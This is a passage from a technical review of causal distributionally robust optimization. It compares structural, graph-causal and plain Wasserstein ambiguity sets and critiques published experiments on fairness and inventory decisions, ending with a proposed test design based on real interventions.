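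These comparisons can give different answers. Consider again the model $A:=U_A$, $E:=2A+U_E$, where the learner predicts education by $bA$ and the loss is squared error. To cover a shift of everyone's age by 1, the plain ball with a feature-space cost needs a radius of $\sqrt5$, and the structural causal ball with a noise-space cost needs a radius of 1. The plain worst-case loss is then

$$\Big(\sqrt{(2-b)^2+1}+\sqrt5\,\sqrt{1+b^2}\Big)^2,$$

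which is smallest at $b\approx0.41$. The best coefficient for the structural causal ball is 2.

| Test population | Error of the structural rule, $b=2$ | Error of the plain rule, $b=0.41$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 3.53 |
| Age raised by 1 | 1.00 | 6.06 |
| Effect of age halved | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| Education set to 0 | 4.00 | 0.17 |

The structural rule is much better under the shift that both sets cover, but the plain rule is better when the education equation changes. If the analyst instead tuned the plain radius on plentiful data from the original population, the best radius would be 0. Both rules would then have $b=2$, so the comparison would show no difference.

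The example also shows why a comparison should vary the ground cost and the requirement that noises stay independent separately. A plain ball with the noise-space cost also gives $b=2$ at every radius, so the structural rule's advantage under the age shift comes from the ground cost, not from the independence requirement.

### Worst-case losses for age and education

Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) compare their structural causal set with the graph-causal set at equal radius. They simulate the model $E:=\alpha A+U_E$ with slopes $\alpha$ between $-1$ and 1. For each of five fixed functions of age and education, they estimate the largest expected value over each set. They train no model and use no test data.

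The experiment had no direct method for computing the graph-causal distance, so it used 10,000 distributions drawn from random Gaussian plans that respect the graph. It used another 10,000 to explore the structural causal set. The table gives the percentage by which the graph-causal worst case exceeded the structural one.

| Function | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
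| Absolute difference | 2.70 | 6.35 | 9.95 | 13.6 |
| Squared difference | 5.54 | 12.9 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| Absolute sum | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Squared sum | 1.10 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 1.86 |
| Sum of squares | 2.46 | 5.15 | 7.53 | 11.2 |

The fixed equations can explain the gap between the difference and the sum. If age raises education, a structural adversary who makes people older also makes them better educated, which helps increase the sum but works against increasing the difference. The graph-causal adversary can first weaken the link between age and education.

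The percentages are less reliable, because the largest loss among sampled distributions is usually below the true maximum. Underestimating the maximum for the graph-causal set makes the gap look too small, while underestimating it for the structural set makes the gap look too large. The two squared functions don't require sampling, because their expected values depend only on means, variances and the covariance. With a slope of 0.5 and squared Euclidean costs, each worst case exceeds the structural one by the following exact percentages.

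| Set and ground cost | Squared difference, radius 0.1 | Squared difference, radius 0.4 | Squared sum, radius 0.1 | Squared sum, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-causal, feature-space cost | 3.0 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Graph-causal, noise-space cost | 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Plain, feature-space cost | 8.3 | 27.4 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Plain, noise-space cost | 3.2 | 9.9 | 4.5 | 14.7 |

Under either of these costs, the graph-causal gap for the squared difference at radius 0.4 is at most about 14% for any slope between $-1$ and 1, but the reported gap is 29.6%. Either the sampling missed the worst structural distributions, or the simulation measured transport differently.

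Which function has the larger gap depends on the cost. At this slope, the difference has the larger gap under the feature-space cost, as in the published results, but the sum has the larger gap under the noise-space cost, the kind the paper's theory assumes.

Ehyaei and colleagues (2025) report no percentages for the plain ball and show it only in a heat map, where it spreads in all directions while the structural set keeps the slope of the data. The simulation therefore confirms the order of the sets, but it meets none of the fairer criteria and its data involve no real intervention. Ehyaei and colleagues say that further work on applications such as transfer learning and fairness is needed to show the method's advantages.

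### Fairness tests on real records

Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) do train models in their experiments. They use Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, and COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting reoffending. Sex is the sensitive attribute in both. They take the causal graphs from earlier work on fairness and estimate the coefficients by fitting linear equations to the data. In the Adult model, for instance, sex, age, country and marital status affect education, and all five affect working hours.

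The classifier is a logistic regression, trained with the causal method or one of three baselines: ordinary training; adversarial training, which moves each person's features by up to a fixed distance and ignores the causal model; and the Ross method, which adds a term that rewards the classifier when a small change to a person's features would bring a favourable decision.

The main measure is the unfair area, the share of people for whom someone within a small causal distance receives a different prediction. A person's twin of the other sex is at distance zero, so the unfair area includes everyone whose prediction changes with sex. A separate measure counts people whose prediction changes after a small shift in the noises, with sex held fixed. The table gives averages over 100 random seeds, in per cent, for a distance of 0.05.

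| Data and training method | Accuracy | Unfair area | Prediction changes with sex | Prediction changes with a small shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 79 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Adult, adversarial | 79 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Adult, Ross | 78 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Adult, causal | 73 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| COMPAS, ordinary | 68 | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| COMPAS, adversarial | 67 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| COMPAS, Ross | 67 | 33 | 30 | 4 |
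| COMPAS, causal | 66 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Synthetic, ordinary | 69 | 40 | 38 | 15 |
| Synthetic, adversarial | 67 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Synthetic, Ross | 69 | 44 | 43 | 18 |
| Synthetic, causal | 66 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

On COMPAS, the causal method cuts the unfair area from 26% to 5% and lowers accuracy by two points. On Adult, it lowers accuracy by six points and reduces the unfair area, which was already small, by one point. The accuracy column matters because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has an unfair area of zero.

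On the real data, the improvement comes almost entirely from treating counterfactual twins alike. Against small shifts, the causal method does no better than ordinary training on COMPAS and slightly worse on Adult, where Ehyaei and colleagues (2024) suspect that the linear equations fit poorly. Changing sex has zero transport cost, so the ambiguity set includes such changes even at radius zero. Training on the counterfactual loss alone, with no transport budget, might therefore have achieved most of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't include that baseline.

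The synthetic data allow a check on how much accuracy fairness has to cost. Writing $S$ for the sensitive attribute, the equations are

$$S:=U_S,\qquad X_1:=2S+U_1,\qquad X_2:=S-X_1+U_2,$$

where $S$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the other noises are standard normal, and the log-odds of a positive label are $X_1+X_2$. This sum equals $S+U_2$, so the sensitive attribute itself makes a positive label more likely. The best possible classifier is right about 70% of the time. The best classifier that treats twins alike uses only $U_2$ and is right about 68% of the time. Perfect counterfactual fairness thus costs about two points here. The causal method gives up three and still treats 3% of twins differently, so it comes fairly close to the best available trade-off.

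The experiments do not include a plain Wasserstein ball. The closest competitor is adversarial training, which has no budget shared across data points. The paper gives no training radii, so we cannot tell whether the methods had equal coverage or were tuned separately. The unfair area metric uses the causal method's own distance, and on Adult and COMPAS that distance depends on the same fitted equations as the training. If those equations misstate the effects of sex, the method could score well while treating the real counterfactuals unequally. The counterfactual twins are calculated, and no data come from a real intervention.

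### Stocking decisions with tuned radii

Yang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison between causal and plain transport plans, because their two methods differ only in the causal condition. Both use the same ground cost, which allows covariates to move but not demand, and both extend their orders to new covariate values in the same way. Yang and colleagues choose the hyperparameters by five-fold cross-validation and use a test set of 10,000 points.

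The task is again to stock a product before demand is known. A unit of unmet demand costs 1, and an unsold unit costs between 0.2 and 1. The synthetic data contain 10 to 300 covariate values, with 1 to 100 demand observations at each. The largest combinations are left out because they exceeded the solver's capacity. Most settings are repeated 20 times, and those with 10 covariate values are repeated 50 times.

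The causal condition should help in this problem because a causal adversary gains little by slightly changing the covariate. If an unsold unit costs 0.2, the best order at a given covariate value covers demand on five days out of six. Ordering one more unit then costs 0.2 on five days and saves 1 on the sixth, so the average cost stays the same. A slight change in the covariate changes the order slightly, which therefore has almost no effect on the average cost. A plain adversary can change the covariate so that high-demand days get smaller orders and low-demand days get larger ones. To guard against this, the learner has to make orders less responsive to the covariate.

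The results agree with this reasoning:

- With one observation per covariate value, the two methods perform identically, as the theory requires.
- With more observations, the causal method has lower costs, especially when unmet demand costs more than unsold stock.
- The advantage is largest with 3 or 10 observations per value and fades with 30 or 100.
- It generally grows with the number of covariate values.

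In the trader's example, however, more observations per signal value widened the gap between the two worst cases at a fixed radius. Yang and colleagues suggest that the plain worst case distorts the conditional distributions less when each has many observations. Tuning may also contribute, because cross-validation can choose a small radius when data are plentiful, and both methods then approach ordinary training. A comparison at equal radii would not show this effect of tuning.

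Rules with the same worst-case loss can have different costs on new data, so the ambiguity set alone does not determine performance. The experiments include two ways of extending the orders to new covariate values, both optimal for the causal ball. The one that minimizes the steepest change in orders does better when there are few covariate values or few observations per value. The other, which keeps the total change small, does better when data are plentiful.

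This experiment meets the tuning criterion but does not test equal coverage. It measures how well the rules work on new observations, not how well they work after an intervention. A good result also would not support using structural equations, because the causal condition here concerns only the order of information.

### The entropy version and its benchmarks

Zhang and Wang test their causal Sinkhorn method on a similar stocking problem with synthetic data. They compare it with the Sinkhorn set without the causal constraint, the causal ball of Yang and colleagues, and a Kullback–Leibler ball. All methods use the same averaged decision trees, and cross-validation sets their parameters. Each sample has 20 to 100 observations and 5 or 10 covariates.

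The score measures how much of the gap in cost between ordinary training (0%) and perfect information (100%) a method closes on new data.

| Observations per covariate value | Average score, unsquared costs | Average score, squared costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 42.7% |
| 10 | 42.3% | 36.2% |

The scores are highest with one observation per covariate value, where the causal constraint has no effect. The gain of about 61% over ordinary training must therefore come from the other parts of the method.

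Much of the improvement may arise because ordinary training is a weak baseline for this decision rule. Even the smallest version of the rule, a single tree with two levels of branching, has 22 parameters for one product and five covariates. With 20 observations it can easily overfit, and many kinds of regularisation would help.

The comparisons with 5 or 10 observations per covariate value are more informative about the causal constraint. In these settings, the non-causal Sinkhorn set differs from the new method only in the constraint, and the causal ball of Yang and colleagues differs only in the entropy term. Zhang and Wang report that both versions of their method have higher average scores than all three benchmarks in nearly every setting. This suggests that the causal constraint and the entropy term both help, although the samples are small. For example, with 20 observations and 10 per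 covariate value, the training data contain only two distinct covariate vectors.

Zhang and Wang also apply the method to choosing substitute products from stock, using synthetic data, and to selecting a portfolio, using real data. To make covariates repeat in the portfolio data, they group similar ones with a nearest-neighbour method, so the comparison also depends on the grouping. One version uses ten observations per group.

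These tests, like those of Yang and colleagues, meet the criterion that parameters be tuned separately. They do not equalise coverage, and the portfolio data are market outcomes rather than the results of an intervention.

### Testing on interventions

Visentin and Cheridito's prediction test, described earlier, uses simulated interventions and compares regressions instead of ambiguity sets. A direct test would need data from before and after a real change, such as a new admissions policy or a relocation of vending machines. The analyst could tune each method's radius on one such change and measure that method's loss on another. Validation within the original population can't replace this tuning, because it selects the radius for accuracy on that population, and that radius may be too small for a later shift.

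Such a test should include at least one change that alters the make-up of the population but leaves the equations intact, as when older people move into a region, and one that alters an equation, as when education comes to depend less on age. A method that fixes the equations should do well on the first and may do badly on the second, so testing only one would largely decide the result in advance. The test should also include a plain ball with the same noise-space cost, to show whether any advantage comes from the cost or from the restriction on distributions.
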